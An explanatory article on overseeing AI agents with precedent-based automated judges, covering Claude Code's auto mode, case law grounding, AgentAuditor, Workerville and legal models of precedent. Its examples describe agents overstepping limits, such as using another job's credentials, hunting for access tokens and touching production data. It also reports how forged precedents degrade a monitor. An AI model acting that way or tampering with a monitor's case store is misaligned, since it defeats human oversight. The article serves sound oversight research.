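# Automated Oversight by Precedent and Its Limits on New Kinds of Cases

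## What does it mean to oversee an AI system by precedent?

In oversight by precedent, an automated judge (the overseer) compares each action an AI system takes with similar cases that people have already decided, and rules accordingly. The overseer is usually a language model, and it can approve an action, block it or rate it. A precedent is a past case stored with its label, which is the decision people made on it (such as "approve" or "block"), and sometimes with their reason. The precedents an overseer can consult form its precedent store, which lawyers and computer scientists call a case base.

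The method draws on common law, in which courts follow earlier decisions, and on case-based reasoning, a branch of AI research that began in the 1980s. It works best when a new case resembles an old one. It has difficulty with behaviour that nobody had seen when people filled the store of past cases.

### Why people do not review every action

An AI agent is a language model that can run commands, edit files and call other programs, sometimes for hours on a single task. Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, originally asked its user for permission before each command or file change. After a while, people stop reading these requests. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of them, a habit the company calls approval fatigue. Its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives a figure of 97%.

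A high approval rate proves little by itself, since most commands are harmless. An experiment in the same article gives better evidence. Anthropic had a research vendor hire 1,053 professional testers to work in a test environment without knowing which behaviour the study measured. Once in each session, the vendor replaced the text of a permission request with a plainly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while Anthropic's automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5% after fifty or more requests. The comparison probably favours the automated check somewhat, because Anthropic was testing its own product and the testers had no project of their own to lose, but these two factors seem unlikely to
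explain such a large gap.

Language models now do part of the reviewing. In Claude Code's "auto mode", a model reads the user's messages and the agent's proposed action, then allows or blocks the action. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the decisions go back to the user. Passing a case to a human is called escalation. OpenAI monitors its internal agents in layers, which *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists as activation probes (small detectors that read a model's internal state), a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent, an automated investigation and, finally, a human response.

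Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves, and an earlier test shows why. The automated check let through 17% of the 52 real actions the company had collected in which the agent went further than its user wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model had identified the danger but treated something in the session as consent, such as the user's earlier approval of a similar action. Anthropic comments that "one approval isn't a pattern". Auto mode runs on written rules, but this is a small example of a problem with precedent, in which a bad inference is drawn from an old decision to a new case that resembles it.

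### Three ways to tell an overseer what people want

An overseer is useful only if it decides as the people responsible would have, so they need a way to convey to it what they want.

Developers can write rules. Auto mode has more than twenty rules for blocking, along with a list of exceptions. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) presents two models built to reason about how a written policy applies to a piece of content. A developer can change the standard immediately by rewriting the policy, but the reasoning takes time and computing power. Chen and Zhang (2023), in *Case Law Grounding*, also point out that guidelines can be ambiguous in edge cases and that different people read the same guideline differently.

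They can also label examples and train a classifier, a program that sorts inputs into categories, on them. In the traditional method OpenAI describes, people select thousands of safe and unsafe examples by hand, and training adjusts the classifier until it sorts them as the labellers did. The classifier is not given the policy that guided the labellers. It is fast and inexpensive to run, and OpenAI acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still outperform models that take a policy as input. But collecting the examples is slow, and someone has to retrain the classifier whenever the policy changes.

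The remaining option is oversight by precedent, in which people keep the labelled cases and show the overseer the relevant few when it has to decide. Chen and Zhang built such a system for deciding whether to remove Reddit comments and for rating how toxic social media posts are. As with training, people convey what they want through examples, but the overseer isn't retrained, so a new case or a corrected label can take effect with the next decision. An auditor can also look up which cases the overseer relied on. Li, Dong and colleagues (2024) note in *LLMs-as-Judges*, a survey of language models as evaluators, that well-structured examples help a model match what users expect, especially on complex tasks or ambiguous queries.

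A developer can combine all of these approaches, and people still disagree about whether rules or cases work better in new situations. A rule requires someone to have foreseen the kind of case in general terms, while a precedent only requires someone to have decided a similar case.

### A coding agent and two precedents

In an invented example, a coding agent works for an online shop, and an overseer approves or blocks each of its actions. The people who run the shop describe actions by factors, which are features that count either for approval or for blocking. The factors for approval are "requested by the user", "reversible" and "tested". The factors for blocking are "touches live data" and "uses credentials issued for another task". Credentials are the passwords and access tokens that let a program into a system.

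The precedent store holds two cases. In the first, the user asked the agent to deactivate some expired discount codes in the shop's live database. The agent had not tested the command on a copy, but the command changed only one setting per code, and a second command could change them all back. The human reviewer approved the action because it was reversible.

In the second, the user asked the agent to remove duplicate customer records from the same database. The agent's account did not have permission to delete anything, so the agent used the nightly backup job's password. The reviewer blocked the action because of the password.

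| | Precedent 1 | Precedent 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Requested by the user | yes | yes |
| Reversible | yes | no |
| Tested | no | no |
| Touches live data | yes | yes |
| Uses credentials issued for another task | no | yes |
| Label | approve | block |
| Reason | reversible | the credentials |

The deletion in Precedent 2 was also irreversible, and the reviewer may well have disliked that too. But the recorded reason is the credentials, and someone reading the store later can rely only on the record.

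Both stories resemble real incidents. Anthropic's internal log of its agents' misbehaviour includes attempts to run migrations (changes to a database's structure or contents) on a production database. It also includes an agent that hit a login error and began searching configuration files for other access tokens. Auto mode blocks that kind of search because the tokens might belong to a different task.

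### From a new action to a decision

A store may hold thousands of precedents, too many to show the overseer for each action, so a retrieval step picks out a few. Retrieval usually relies on embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers, often a thousand or more, that a model computes from a text so that texts with similar content get similar lists. Each list can be treated as a point in space, with similar texts close together. The retrieval program computes the embedding of the new action, measures its distance to every stored case, and returns the five or ten closest.

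Chen and Zhang regard this distance as a reasonable stand-in for relevance where nobody has built anything better. Lawyers have something better in indexes where experts record the aspects of a case that make it usable as a precedent. Distance between embeddings doesn't include that knowledge. For example, two commands that delete the same rows, one with the agent's own password and one with the backup job's, may have nearly identical embeddings because they differ by only a word or two, even though that difference decided Precedent 2.

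What happens around retrieval has had a standard description since the 1990s. Aamodt and Plaza (1994), in *Case-Based Reasoning*, start from a physician whose patient reminds him of someone he treated two weeks ago. If the resemblance lies in important symptoms, and not in the colour of the patient's hair, he can use the earlier diagnosis and treatment. They break the process into a cycle of four steps:

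1. Retrieve the most similar past case or cases.
2. Reuse what they contain to propose a solution.
3. Revise the proposal: test it, either in the real world or by asking a teacher, and repair it if it fails.
4. Retain whatever is likely to help with future problems.

Suppose the user asks the agent to hide a discontinued product in the live catalogue. The command sets one switch, which another command can reset. The factors match those of Precedent 1, so retrieval returns it, and the overseer reuses its label and approves. It later turns out that hiding a product also sends a cancellation notice to every customer with an open order, which nobody can take back. In the revise step, a person corrects the record to mark the action as irreversible and changes the label to "block". In the retain step, the corrected case goes into the store, where the overseer can retrieve it for the next request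 of this kind.

*A General Retrieval-Augmented Generation Framework for Multimodal Case-Based Reasoning Applications* (2025) defines a case as a triple C = (P, S, R), where P is the problem, S is the solution and R is the result of applying that solution. For an overseer, P is the proposed action with its context, S is the label, and R is what happened afterwards. R can't show whether a blocked action would have done harm, because the action never ran. Wrong approvals tend to be discovered through their consequences, but wrong blocks can remain in the case store for years unless a user complains.

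Current agents seldom complete the whole cycle. According to *Transferable Expertise for Autonomous Agents via Real-World Case-Based Learning* (2026), most work on language-model agents uses past cases mainly as examples in the prompt, which amounts to retrieving and reusing them. An overseer that does only this learns nothing from its mistakes. But if it retained its own rulings unchecked, it would soon be following itself, when a precedent is supposed to record what people decided. Someone therefore has to review the cases before they are stored, and automated oversight was needed in the first place because too few people were available to review cases.

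Reusing a past decision is simpler for an overseer than for a physician, who can adjust an old treatment to a new patient. With only two labels, the overseer either adopts the old one or does not, so nearly all the difficulty lies in judging whether the precedent applies.

Common-law courts have been making that judgment for centuries. Under the doctrine of *stare decisis*, Latin for standing by what has been decided, earlier decisions limit what a court may do in a later case, a limit called precedential constraint. The court can still distinguish a precedent, which means declining to follow it because the new case differs in a way that matters. Chen and Zhang copy this practice directly. Their overseer first marks each retrieved case as a precedent or as one that "doesn't apply", then bases its final decision on the precedents.

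Similarity alone is not enough to decide a new case. Suppose the agent, at the user's request, makes a reversible change to live data with credentials issued for another task. This action shares three factors with Precedent 1 and three with Precedent 2, and the two labels conflict. Early researchers on law and AI made use of such conflicts. Aamodt and Plaza describe HYPO, a program from Edwina Rissland's group at the University of Massachusetts, which used precedents to build arguments for both parties and did not try to produce a single answer. An overseer cannot stop at arguments for both sides, because the agent is waiting for a decision. It needs to test whether the past decisions permit only one answer, which makes the new case settled, or permit either, which makes it unsettled. Legal theorists have developed formal models for this, some of which depend on the reasons recorded for past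 decisions.

### Two kinds of distribution shift

Distribution shift is a difference between the cases people used to build a system and the cases it handles once deployed. The term covers two different problems. Here *x* stands for a case, including everything about it that bears on the decision, and *y* stands for the decision that the responsible people would make.

With new inputs, the mix of cases *p*(*x*) changes while the standard *p*(*y* | *x*) stays the same, which machine-learning researchers call covariate shift. Suppose the shop gives its agent access to the company's email account, and the agent proposes a message to four thousand customers. The people in charge know what they think of unrequested mass mailings, and they thought the same last year. Both stored labels are still correct, but they concern databases, and the list of factors has no entry for reaching people outside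 the company. A retrieval program that returns the five nearest cases will still return five, however little they resemble the new one.

When the standard changes, *p*(*y* | *x*) changes, though the cases may look the same as before. This is usually called concept drift. After a bad outage, the shop's managers decide that no agent may touch live data with an untested command, even a reversible one. The action in Precedent 1 was untested, so its label is now wrong. When the agent next proposes to deactivate some discount codes, retrieval finds a perfect match and the overseer approves the action, even though the managers have just forbidden it. Chen and Zhang note that the norms of online communities change in this way as their membership changes. OpenAI recommends written policies for harms that are still evolving, because revising a policy is faster than retraining a classifier.

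The overseer needs additional precedents to handle new inputs, but if the standard changes, old precedents have to be relabelled or withdrawn. A program may be able to detect an unfamiliar action by measuring how far it is from every stored precedent. The overseer can't tell from an action that the managers have changed their minds, so it can learn this only from them.

The distinction is less clear when a case is so new that nobody has a view on it yet. There is no existing standard to apply, so the first person to decide the case sets one.

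## How are such overseers built, and how well do they judge familiar cases?

A familiar case is one that closely resembles a case already in the precedent store. Three overseers built for such cases are case law grounding, which judges social media posts, and AgentAuditor and the judge in a benchmark called Workerville, which both read records of what AI agents have done. All three retrieve precedents by comparing embeddings. Case law grounding then decides by a vote among the retrieved precedents, while in the other two a language model reads the precedents and reaches its own verdict.

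### Precedents as votes

Chen and Zhang built a system called case law grounding for Reddit comments and toxic posts. Given a new comment, it retrieves the 15 past comments with the closest embeddings. A language model, GPT-4 Turbo, then considers each past comment in a separate prompt, along with the moderator's decision on it and the new comment. The model labels the past comment "relevant" or "not relevant" to the new decision, but is not asked whether to remove the new comment.

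A program decides the verdict by majority vote among the precedents the model marks as relevant. If the model marks six past comments, and moderators removed four of those and kept two, the system removes the new one. If the vote ties, the program uses the label of the closest precedent. It does the same when the model marks none of the 15 precedents as relevant, because it treats them all as tied on zero votes. The system therefore always returns a verdict, even when the model has found no relevant precedent. In the earlier online shop example, an overseer built this way could approve a message to four thousand customers on the basis of a case about discount codes. An overseer of agents would do better to escalate when no precedent is marked as relevant.

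The prompt also shows the model each past decision while it judges relevance, so a model that already leans towards removal could mark the removed comments as relevant and reject the rest. The vote would then only repeat that initial leaning. The published experiments don't include a version with the past decisions hidden.

*Case as Judge* (2026) takes voting further and uses no language model after retrieval, whereas earlier moderation systems such as Class-RAG pass the retrieved examples to one. Every stored case has its own similarity threshold and casts one vote, according to its current label, if the new content meets that threshold. People change the policy by relabeling precedents, without changing the embedding models. Leaving out the language model avoids judgments that shift with the wording and layout of a prompt, but it also removes the step that could have rejected a precedent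 for being similar only in ways that don't matter to the decision.

### Precedents as worked examples

Luo, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *AgentAuditor*, describe an overseer that reads the complete record of an agent's session and labels it safe or unsafe. It judges after the fact, so in this form it suits auditing better than blocking. It works in five steps:

1. A language model reads each record in a dataset and notes the scenario (such as online shopping), the type of risk and the way the agent behaved. An embedding model converts the full record and each of the three notes into lists of 512 numbers.
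2. A clustering algorithm sorts the records into groups of similar ones, and the system stores the record nearest the centre of each group. From R-Judge, an older benchmark of 564 agent records, this produced a store of 24 precedents.
3. For each stored record, the language model receives the human label and writes out reasoning that leads to it.
4. When a new record arrives, the system finds the eight precedents whose full text is most similar, ranks them again by their notes, and keeps the best three.
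5. The language model reads those three, with their reasoning, and labels the new record.

The second ranking in step 4 gives each candidate precedent *j* a score for the new record *i*:

score(*j*) = *w*ₛ · sim(*s*ᵢ, *s*ⱼ) + *w*ᵣ · sim(*r*ᵢ, *r*ⱼ) + *w*_b · sim(*b*ᵢ, *b*ⱼ)

Here *s*, *r* and *b* are the embeddings of the notes on scenario, risk and behaviour, and the *w*'s are weights the researchers found by trial. The function sim is cosine similarity, which is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction.

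The notes may separate cases that plain retrieval confuses. For example, the two deletion commands described earlier differ only in the password they use, and the note on one command's behaviour might mention that its password was borrowed. This helps only if the model records that detail when it writes the note and a suitable precedent is among the first eight.

The model writes the reasoning in step 3 after people have labelled the records, and they supply only "safe" or "unsafe". If a model is told that the deletion in Precedent 2 was unsafe, it might well write that nobody could undo it, although the reviewer blocked it because of the password. The store would then hold a correct label with an incorrect reason, and that reason would guide later verdicts.

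The judge in *Workerville* (Luo, Mao and colleagues, 2026) uses reasons written by people. The paper, whose team includes two of AgentAuditor's researchers, studies how pressure from supervisors, bad advice from other agents and misleading memories change what an agent does. This required judging thousands of sessions on three questions: whether the agent disclosed protected information, whether it carried out a harmful operation, and whether it quietly did its job badly. Each question has its own store of examples, with 241, 238 and 477 respectively. Three experts independently reviewed every example, settled their disagreements by discussion, and recorded a label, the evidence and a reason. For each new session, the judge receives the three closest examples and a written definition of the offence, so it combines rules with precedents.

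| | Case law grounding | AgentAuditor | Workerville's judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it judges | posts and comments | records of agent sessions | records of agent sessions |
| Precedents retrieved | 15 | 3 | 3 |
| Reasons stored | none | written by a model | written by experts |
| Source of the verdict | vote of the relevant precedents | language model | language model |
| Written rules in the prompt | no | no detailed policy | yes |

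### Precedents against written guidelines

Chen and Zhang compared case law grounding with the same model working from written guidelines. For three Reddit communities, the guidelines were the published community rules, and the correct answer was what the moderators had actually done. For toxicity, the guidelines were the instructions from an existing dataset in which people had rated posts from 1 to 5. The correct answer was a group's average rating, rounded to a whole number. One group had often seen toxic posts without being targeted, and the other had also been targeted. The researchers ran the same comparison with 95 human judges recruited to match the communities and groups.

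| Gain in accuracy over written guidelines, in percentage points | Language model | Human judges |
|---|---|---|
| r/Games | 32.9 | 16.0 |
| r/Coronavirus | 23.9 | 23.3 |
| r/AmItheAsshole | 10.6 (not significant) | 3.3 (not significant) |
| Raters who had seen toxic posts | 23.6 | 16.7 |
| Raters who had also been targets | 20.8 | 19.1 |

The exception is r/AmItheAsshole, where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. Chen and Zhang suspect that its moderators are more permissive. The moderators tend to leave doubtful comments up, even under stories they think someone invented. Precedents help most with ambiguous concepts, and they have less to clarify in a community that tolerates ambiguity. Chen and Zhang made this guess after seeing the results, and the experiment can't confirm it.

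These are large gains, but the samples were small. The human judges saw thirty comments from r/AmItheAsshole, twenty from r/Games and only ten from r/Coronavirus, where a gain of 23 points amounts to a little over two comments. The answers counted as correct are also uncertain. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026), people compared conflicting decisions that two models had made under the moderation policy of the social network Bluesky. Their agreement on which decision was better was 0.27, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. If people disagree this much, part of any overseer's error rate comes from the labels used to score it.

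Human judges first marked which of the 15 retrieved comments were precedents, then gave their own verdict, which the precedents did not have to support. When Chen and Zhang ignored that verdict and counted the votes of the chosen precedents, the results were significantly better than with guidelines in four groups. The judges' free verdicts were not significantly better than with guidelines in any of those four. People seem to have been better at recognising a relevant precedent than at acting on it. In r/AmItheAsshole, however, free verdicts beat the guidelines by 20 points, while counting the precedents' votes gave no significant gain.

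That's a reason to make precedents binding, but not a conclusive one. The reported tests compare each version with the guidelines, not with each other, and a significant result can be close to one that just misses significance. Chen and Zhang also tested free verdicts only with people, because the retrieved cases would not all fit into one prompt for the model they used. Current models could easily read 15 comments at once.

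Chen and Zhang recalculated the verdicts as if the system had retrieved only 1, 3, 5 or 10 precedents, and found no significant difference between neighbouring sizes. Accuracy levelled off at three to five precedents for some groups, but it was still rising at ten for r/Games. With one or three, the results were erratic. Sometimes none of the retrieved precedents had the correct label, so even a perfect judge of relevance would have failed. Since the right number varies between groups, and nobody can measure accuracy in use without knowing the correct answers, retrieving too many is safer than retrieving too few for a system that counts votes.

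*Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation* (2026), a more recent test on Reddit comments, suggests that the benefit of precedents also depends on the model. One method in the test retrieves the five most similar past comments from the same community. Laya, one of the models tested, benefited much less from precedents. It often acted as a general detector of bad comments, although the task was to identify which policy a comment had broken.

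### Accuracy on agent records

AgentAuditor produced its best results with Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, a Google model from the winter of 2024–25. On R-Judge, the model labelled 81.2% of records correctly on its own and 96.1% with precedents. Luo and colleagues considered R-Judge too limited, so they built a larger benchmark, ASSEBench, with 2,293 records of agents built on three language models. Of these records, 1,476 concern safety (harm through the agent's own mistakes) and 817 concern security (attacks from outside). Precedents raised Gemini's accuracy from 67.8% to 90.9% on the safety records and from 72.3% to 93.2% on the security records.

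The researchers tested ten models, and every one improved on every dataset. Qwen-2.5-7B, the smallest at seven billion parameters, gained the least on R-Judge, rising from 70.0% to 75.3%. The paper's figures for Qwen-2.5-32B on R-Judge need caution, because the main results give it an accuracy of 95.6% with precedents, while a later comparison of the computing power used gives it 79.1%.

ASSEBench also offers a good test of whether precedents can convey a standard. Some of its safety records are ambiguous, and the researchers labelled those twice, once strictly and once leniently. Without precedents, Gemini scored 82.6% under the lenient standard and 68.0% under the strict one, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet did better under the strict standard, with 83.5% against 74.1%. With precedents labelled under the standard being tested, Gemini reached about 91% on both versions, and Claude reached 86.0%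 on the lenient version and 92.0% on the strict one. Nobody had to describe either standard to the models, so the advantage that people hope for from precedents is fairly clear here.

Luo and colleagues describe AgentAuditor's accuracy as human-level. They asked experts to label samples of 50 records from each dataset. On R-Judge, the average expert scored 95.7%, practically the same as AgentAuditor. On ASSEBench, the experts scored one point higher on security and three points higher on safety.

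Workerville's judge agreed with human labels even more often. The researchers prepared 200 sessions for each of its three questions, half safe and half unsafe, and a different group of experts from the one that had reviewed the precedents labeled them. Using DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Preview, the judge matched the experts in 98.0% of sessions on disclosure, 97.5% on harmful operations and 95.0% on badly done work. Two other models scored two to three points lower. But the researchers didn't test the judge without the precedents, so the benchmark doesn't show how much of the agreement is due to them. The written definitions are detailed, and a recent model might do nearly as well with those alone.

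Accuracy on a test with equal numbers of safe and unsafe actions also overstates how reliable an overseer's alarms will be when most actions are safe. Suppose one action in a hundred is unsafe and the overseer is right 98% of the time on both safe and unsafe actions. In 10,000 actions, it would catch 98 of the 100 unsafe ones but also flag 198 of the 9,900 safe ones, so about two-thirds of its alarms would be false.

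### Which parts of AgentAuditor do the work?

For AgentAuditor there are results with parts of the system switched off, all on R-Judge with the same Gemini model.

| What the model received | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The three best-matching precedents, with reasoning | 96.1% |
| The same, but ranked without the notes on scenario, risk and behaviour | 94.1% |
| The precedents ranked fourth to sixth, with reasoning | 91.3% |
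| The three best-matching precedents, without reasoning | 83.3% |
| Three random precedents, with reasoning | 82.8% |
| No precedents | 81.2% |
| No precedents, but an instruction to reason step by step | 77.8% |
| All the precedents in the store, with reasoning | 72.0% |

Similar precedents without reasoning add about two points, as do random precedents with reasoning, but similar precedents with reasoning add fifteen. Seeing the format of a good answer cannot alone explain this gain, because random precedents with reasoning show the same format. The notes that the model writes in step 1 add only two points.

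The model did worse when shown the whole store than when shown nothing. In case law grounding, more precedents did little harm, possibly because the model considered each one separately and a program did the counting. A 2024 model reading 24 long records in one prompt had a harder task, which newer models may handle better. *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions* (2026) directly tests whether the model draws on the facts of the precedents or mainly on their labels.

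The 96.1% is probably partly due to favourable settings. When Luo and colleagues used two other common clustering methods to pick the 24 precedents from the same records, accuracy fell to about 87% because the store held different cases. Lengthening the embeddings from 512 numbers to 768 lowered accuracy by two and a half points. The researchers chose the embedding model and its length by comparing results on R-Judge itself, so the final score there is somewhat optimistic. ASSEBench is better evidence, and the gains there were even larger.

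### What happens when labels are wrong?

People mislabel cases, and an overseer that follows precedents will repeat their mistakes. Luo and colleagues measured the effect by reversing the labels on some of the 24 precedents, chosen at random. With six wrong labels, accuracy on R-Judge fell from 96.1% to 83.3%. With eight, it was still slightly above the 81.2% that the model scored alone, and with twelve it was below that.

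The researchers call this excellent robustness, because a store with a quarter of its labels wrong is still better than no store. But those six wrong labels also cut the gain from 14.9 points to 2.1. That drop is less surprising given how often the wrong labels would turn up. If retrieval picked all 24 precedents equally often, about 60% of prompts would contain at least one of the six, and 14% would contain two or three. The wrong labels evidently don't always change the model's answer, or accuracy would have fallen further.

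Deliberate tampering does more damage per precedent. When the researchers replaced two of the 24 precedents with forgeries that had wrong labels and persuasive but misleading reasoning, accuracy fell to 89.4%. When they put one forgery among the three examples in every prompt, accuracy fell to 82.7%. One well-made forgery therefore cancels most of the benefit, even when the other two examples are sound. Honest labeling mistakes could have a similar effect in AgentAuditor, because the model writes reasoning to support whatever label it receives.

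### How familiar were the test cases?

In the main tests of case law grounding and AgentAuditor, the precedents and the test cases came from the same datasets. Chen and Zhang randomly shuffled each group's data and used a tenth as precedents and another tenth for testing. AgentAuditor took its precedents from the benchmark it was about to judge, but excluded them from the scoring. The same people had therefore labelled both sets by the same standard, and the test cases resembled the precedents as closely as two random samples of one dataset do. An overseer in use meets these conditions only while it keeps judging the same kinds of cases.

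Luo and colleagues also tested AgentAuditor with precedents from a different dataset. When Gemini judged ASSEBench's safety records using precedents from R-Judge, it scored 86.1%, compared with 90.9% using ASSEBench's own precedents and 67.8% using none. On the security records, the corresponding scores were 85.1%, 93.2% and 72.3%. Most of the gain remained, which is encouraging, but both datasets consist of agent records that people labelled safe or unsafe, and they probably share many of the same kinds of risk.

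Workerville's test cases were even more familiar. The benchmark runs six models on 210 tasks under 16 sets of conditions, so the same task can appear in up to 96 sessions. The researchers kept the test sessions out of the store, but not other sessions with the same task. A judge might therefore have to decide whether an agent leaked a document while looking at a labelled example of another agent leaking the same document. The 95–98% agreement supports using the judge within the benchmark, where it only judges these 210 tasks, but it is weak evidence of how well the judge would do on new tasks.

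### Do newer models still need precedents?

GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 2.0 are now old models, and nobody seems to have published a rerun of either experiment with current ones. *DRAFT* (2026) includes AgentAuditor's results on ASSEBench, but as combined scores for the same old models. *Cumulative and Audited Guardrail Tool Evolution for LLM Agent Safety* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests a new defence on R-Judge and ASSEBench and compares it with four others, but not with AgentAuditor. Workerville uses a recent model, but lacks the comparison that would show whether the earlier results hold for current models.

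On R-Judge, newer models judging without precedents have caught up with AgentAuditor. *AgentDoG* (2026) reports 90.8% for GPT-5.2 and 95.2% for Gemini 3 Flash. *AgentDoG 1.5* (2026) reports 97.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which is higher than any AgentAuditor result, so precedents can add almost nothing on that benchmark.

On ASSEBench's safety records, by contrast, *AgentDoG* reports 77.4% for GPT-5.2 and 78.5% for Gemini 3 Pro. In AgentAuditor's earlier tests, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, scored 81.5% without precedents, and the old Gemini scored 90.9% with them. The prompts probably differed, so the comparison is rough, but it's still odd that much stronger models do no better. One possible explanation is that ASSEBench's labels reflect particular choices about what counts as unsafe, which even a more intelligent model has to be told, and precedents are one way to tell it. The human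 experts who scored 94% on a sample of these records had received the criteria, some training and ten examples beforehand.

Newer collections of agent records are also still difficult to judge. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 97.3% on R-Judge but 75.5% on the more recent ATBench. *BraveGuard* (2026) had models judge sessions in which agents operated a computer. Accuracy ranged from 73% to 84% for GPT-5.4 and from 58% to 76% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, depending on which model powered the agent. *BraveGuard* left out GPT-5.5 because it refused to judge too many of the records.

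In that study, small models trained for the purpose did better, averaging between 82% and 90%. *AgentDoG2* (2026) also finds that its trained models, with four and nine billion parameters, match or exceed GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash in overall accuracy at judging agent safety. Training is therefore an alternative to precedents, as is using a stronger model. *AgentAuditor* includes one direct comparison of training and precedents, on R-Judge. A seven-billion-parameter model trained on 4,000 labelled records scored 81.4%, while its base model, without that training but with 24 precedents, scored 75.3%. QwQ-32B, a larger model that reasons before it answers, scored 95.6% with the same number of precedents.

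A few dozen labelled precedents can help a lot if the model reading them is good enough, but they slow every decision. QwQ-32B needed about 17 seconds of computing time per record on a data-centre GPU without precedents and 37 seconds with them, while the small trained model needed just over two seconds. The difference would matter little in an audit the next morning, but it would cause long delays for an agent that needs approval before each command.

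## When does a past decision settle a new case?

None of the overseers described so far checks whether its precedents compel an answer or leave a choice. Researchers in AI and law, who build formal models of legal reasoning, have defined when past decisions compel an answer. Their definitions use only sets of factors, so they apply to the online shop almost unchanged.

Suppose the shop's agent proposes three more changes to the live database. The user asks for new delivery times on some product pages, and the agent tries the command on a copy first. Later the agent notices some misspelled category names and proposes to correct them, though nobody asked. Then the user asks for new product descriptions. The agent's own account cannot edit those, so it plans to use the nightly backup job's password. A second command can undo any of the three changes.

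| | Factors for approval | Factors for blocking | Label and reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precedent 1 (discount codes) | requested, reversible | live data | approve, because reversible |
| Precedent 2 (duplicate records) | requested | live data, other credentials | block, because of the credentials |
| Delivery times | requested, reversible, tested | live data | not yet decided |
| Category names | reversible | live data | not yet decided |
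| Product descriptions | requested, reversible | live data, other credentials | not yet decided |

### Precedents as rules

The simplest view, which legal theorists call the rule model, is that every decision sets a rule. Precedent 1 would set the rule "approve reversible actions", and Precedent 2 would set the rule "block actions that use credentials issued for another task". The change to the product descriptions is reversible and uses such credentials, so the overseer would have to both approve and block it.

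A court in this position can rewrite one of the rules. Mullins (2026), in *Distinguishing and Reinterpreting in the Reason Model of Precedent*, explains that supporters of the rule model see all distinguishing as a change to the earlier rule. A reviewer who wants to block the new descriptions could amend Precedent 1's rule to "approve reversible actions, unless they use credentials issued for another task".

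The legal philosopher Joseph Raz argued that later judges may only narrow a rule when they rewrite it, and that the narrowed rule must still produce the original decision in every earlier case that relied on it. If judges could rewrite a rule whenever they disliked its result, it is hard to see how it would bind them. The exception for credentials passes Raz's test because the agent used its own credentials to deactivate the discount codes. An exception for live data would fail because the discount codes were live data.

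### The result model

A judge can also ignore the stated reason and look only at the facts and outcome of the earlier case. Under this approach, called the result model, a new case must go the same way as the precedent if the new case is at least as strong for the side that won. That means it has every factor that favoured the winning side in the precedent, and no opposing factor that the precedent lacked.

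In symbols, let *X* be the set of factors in the precedent and *Y* the set in the new case. Let *s* be the decision in the precedent and *s̄* the opposite decision, and write *X*(*s*) for the factors in *X* that favour *s*. The judge must decide the new case for *s* if the store holds a precedent with decision *s* for which

*X*(*s*) ⊆ *Y*(*s*) and *Y*(*s̄*) ⊆ *X*(*s̄*)

where ⊆ means that everything in the set on the left is also in the set on the right.

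The change to the delivery times meets both conditions. Like the change to the discount codes, it was requested and can be reversed, and it has also been tested. The only factor against it is that it involves live data. The reviewer approved the discount codes despite that, so the overseer must approve this change too.

Neither precedent settles whether to approve the change to the category names. Nobody requested this change, and Precedent 1 doesn't show what the reviewer would have done without a request. Precedent 2 doesn't require the overseer to block it, because the agent is using its own credentials. The change to the product descriptions is also unsettled. The borrowed password makes the case for approval weaker than in Precedent 1, but because the change is reversible, the case for blocking it is weaker than in Precedent 2.

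When the result model settles a case, its answer is hard to dispute, because anyone who accepts the old decision can point to no factor that favours deciding the new case differently. But the model does not use the reviewer's explanation. In a store without reasons, such as the one in case law grounding, the cases and their outcomes are all that is available.

### The reason model

John Horty, a philosopher at the University of Maryland, developed the reason model from earlier work by the legal philosopher Grant Lamond. In this model, a judge who gives a reason for a decision ranks that reason above all the opposing factors in the case, and later judges must respect the ranking.

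Mullins illustrates this with a court that lets an airline refuse a passenger's pet crocodile. The court decides that the animal's safety or hygiene risk outweighs the fact that it is leashed or caged. Another passenger later sues over a dog that is leashed but poses a similar risk. The second court cannot use the leash as its reason to rule for this passenger, but it can use the fact that the dog is an assistance animal, which the first court never had to weigh.

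Formally, a precedent is a triple ⟨*X*, *R*, *s*⟩, where *R* is the stated reason, a set of factors taken from *X*(*s*). Let *V* be any set of factors that favour *s*, and *U* any set that favour *s̄*. The precedent places *V* above *U*, written *U* < *V*, if

*U* ⊆ *X*(*s̄*) and *R* ⊆ *V*

In words, *V* contains at least the stated reason, and *U* contains only opposing factors that were present. Precedent 1 implies that "reversible" ranks above "live data", and Precedent 2 implies that "other credentials" ranks above "requested". It does not follow that live data alone outranks a request, because the reviewer did not give live data as a reason.

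A store is inconsistent if its precedents place *V* above *U* and also *U* above *V*. The shop's store is consistent. It would become inconsistent if a reviewer blocked the category names because they are live data, since that would rank "live data" above "reversible", the reverse of Precedent 1.

The reason model permits a decision if the judge can add it to the store, with some reason for it, and keep the store consistent. If the model permits only one decision, that decision is required and the case is settled. If it permits both, the case is unsettled. *Bridging Case-based Reasoning in Law and Reasoning about Classifiers* (Liu, Lorini and colleagues, 2022) treats a store as a classifier with a third output, a question mark, for cases where either outcome would be consistent. An overseer of agents could use the same three outputs: approve, block and escalate.

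Trying out every possible reason would be tedious, but Prakken, in *A Formal Analysis of some Factor- and Precedent-based Accounts of Precedential Constraint*, proves that nobody has to. In a consistent store, decision *s* is required exactly when some precedent with that decision satisfies

*R* ⊆ *Y*(*s*) and *Y*(*s̄*) ⊆ *X*(*s̄*)

This is the test from the result model with *R* in place of *X*(*s*). The stated reason often includes only some of the factors that favoured the winning side, so a new case can match it more easily. The reason model therefore settles every case that the result model settles, and usually others. If every reviewer listed all the favourable factors as the reason, the two models would settle the same cases.

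| | Result model | Reason model |
|---|---|---|
| Delivery times | must approve | must approve |
| Category names | unsettled | must approve |
| Product descriptions | unsettled | unsettled |

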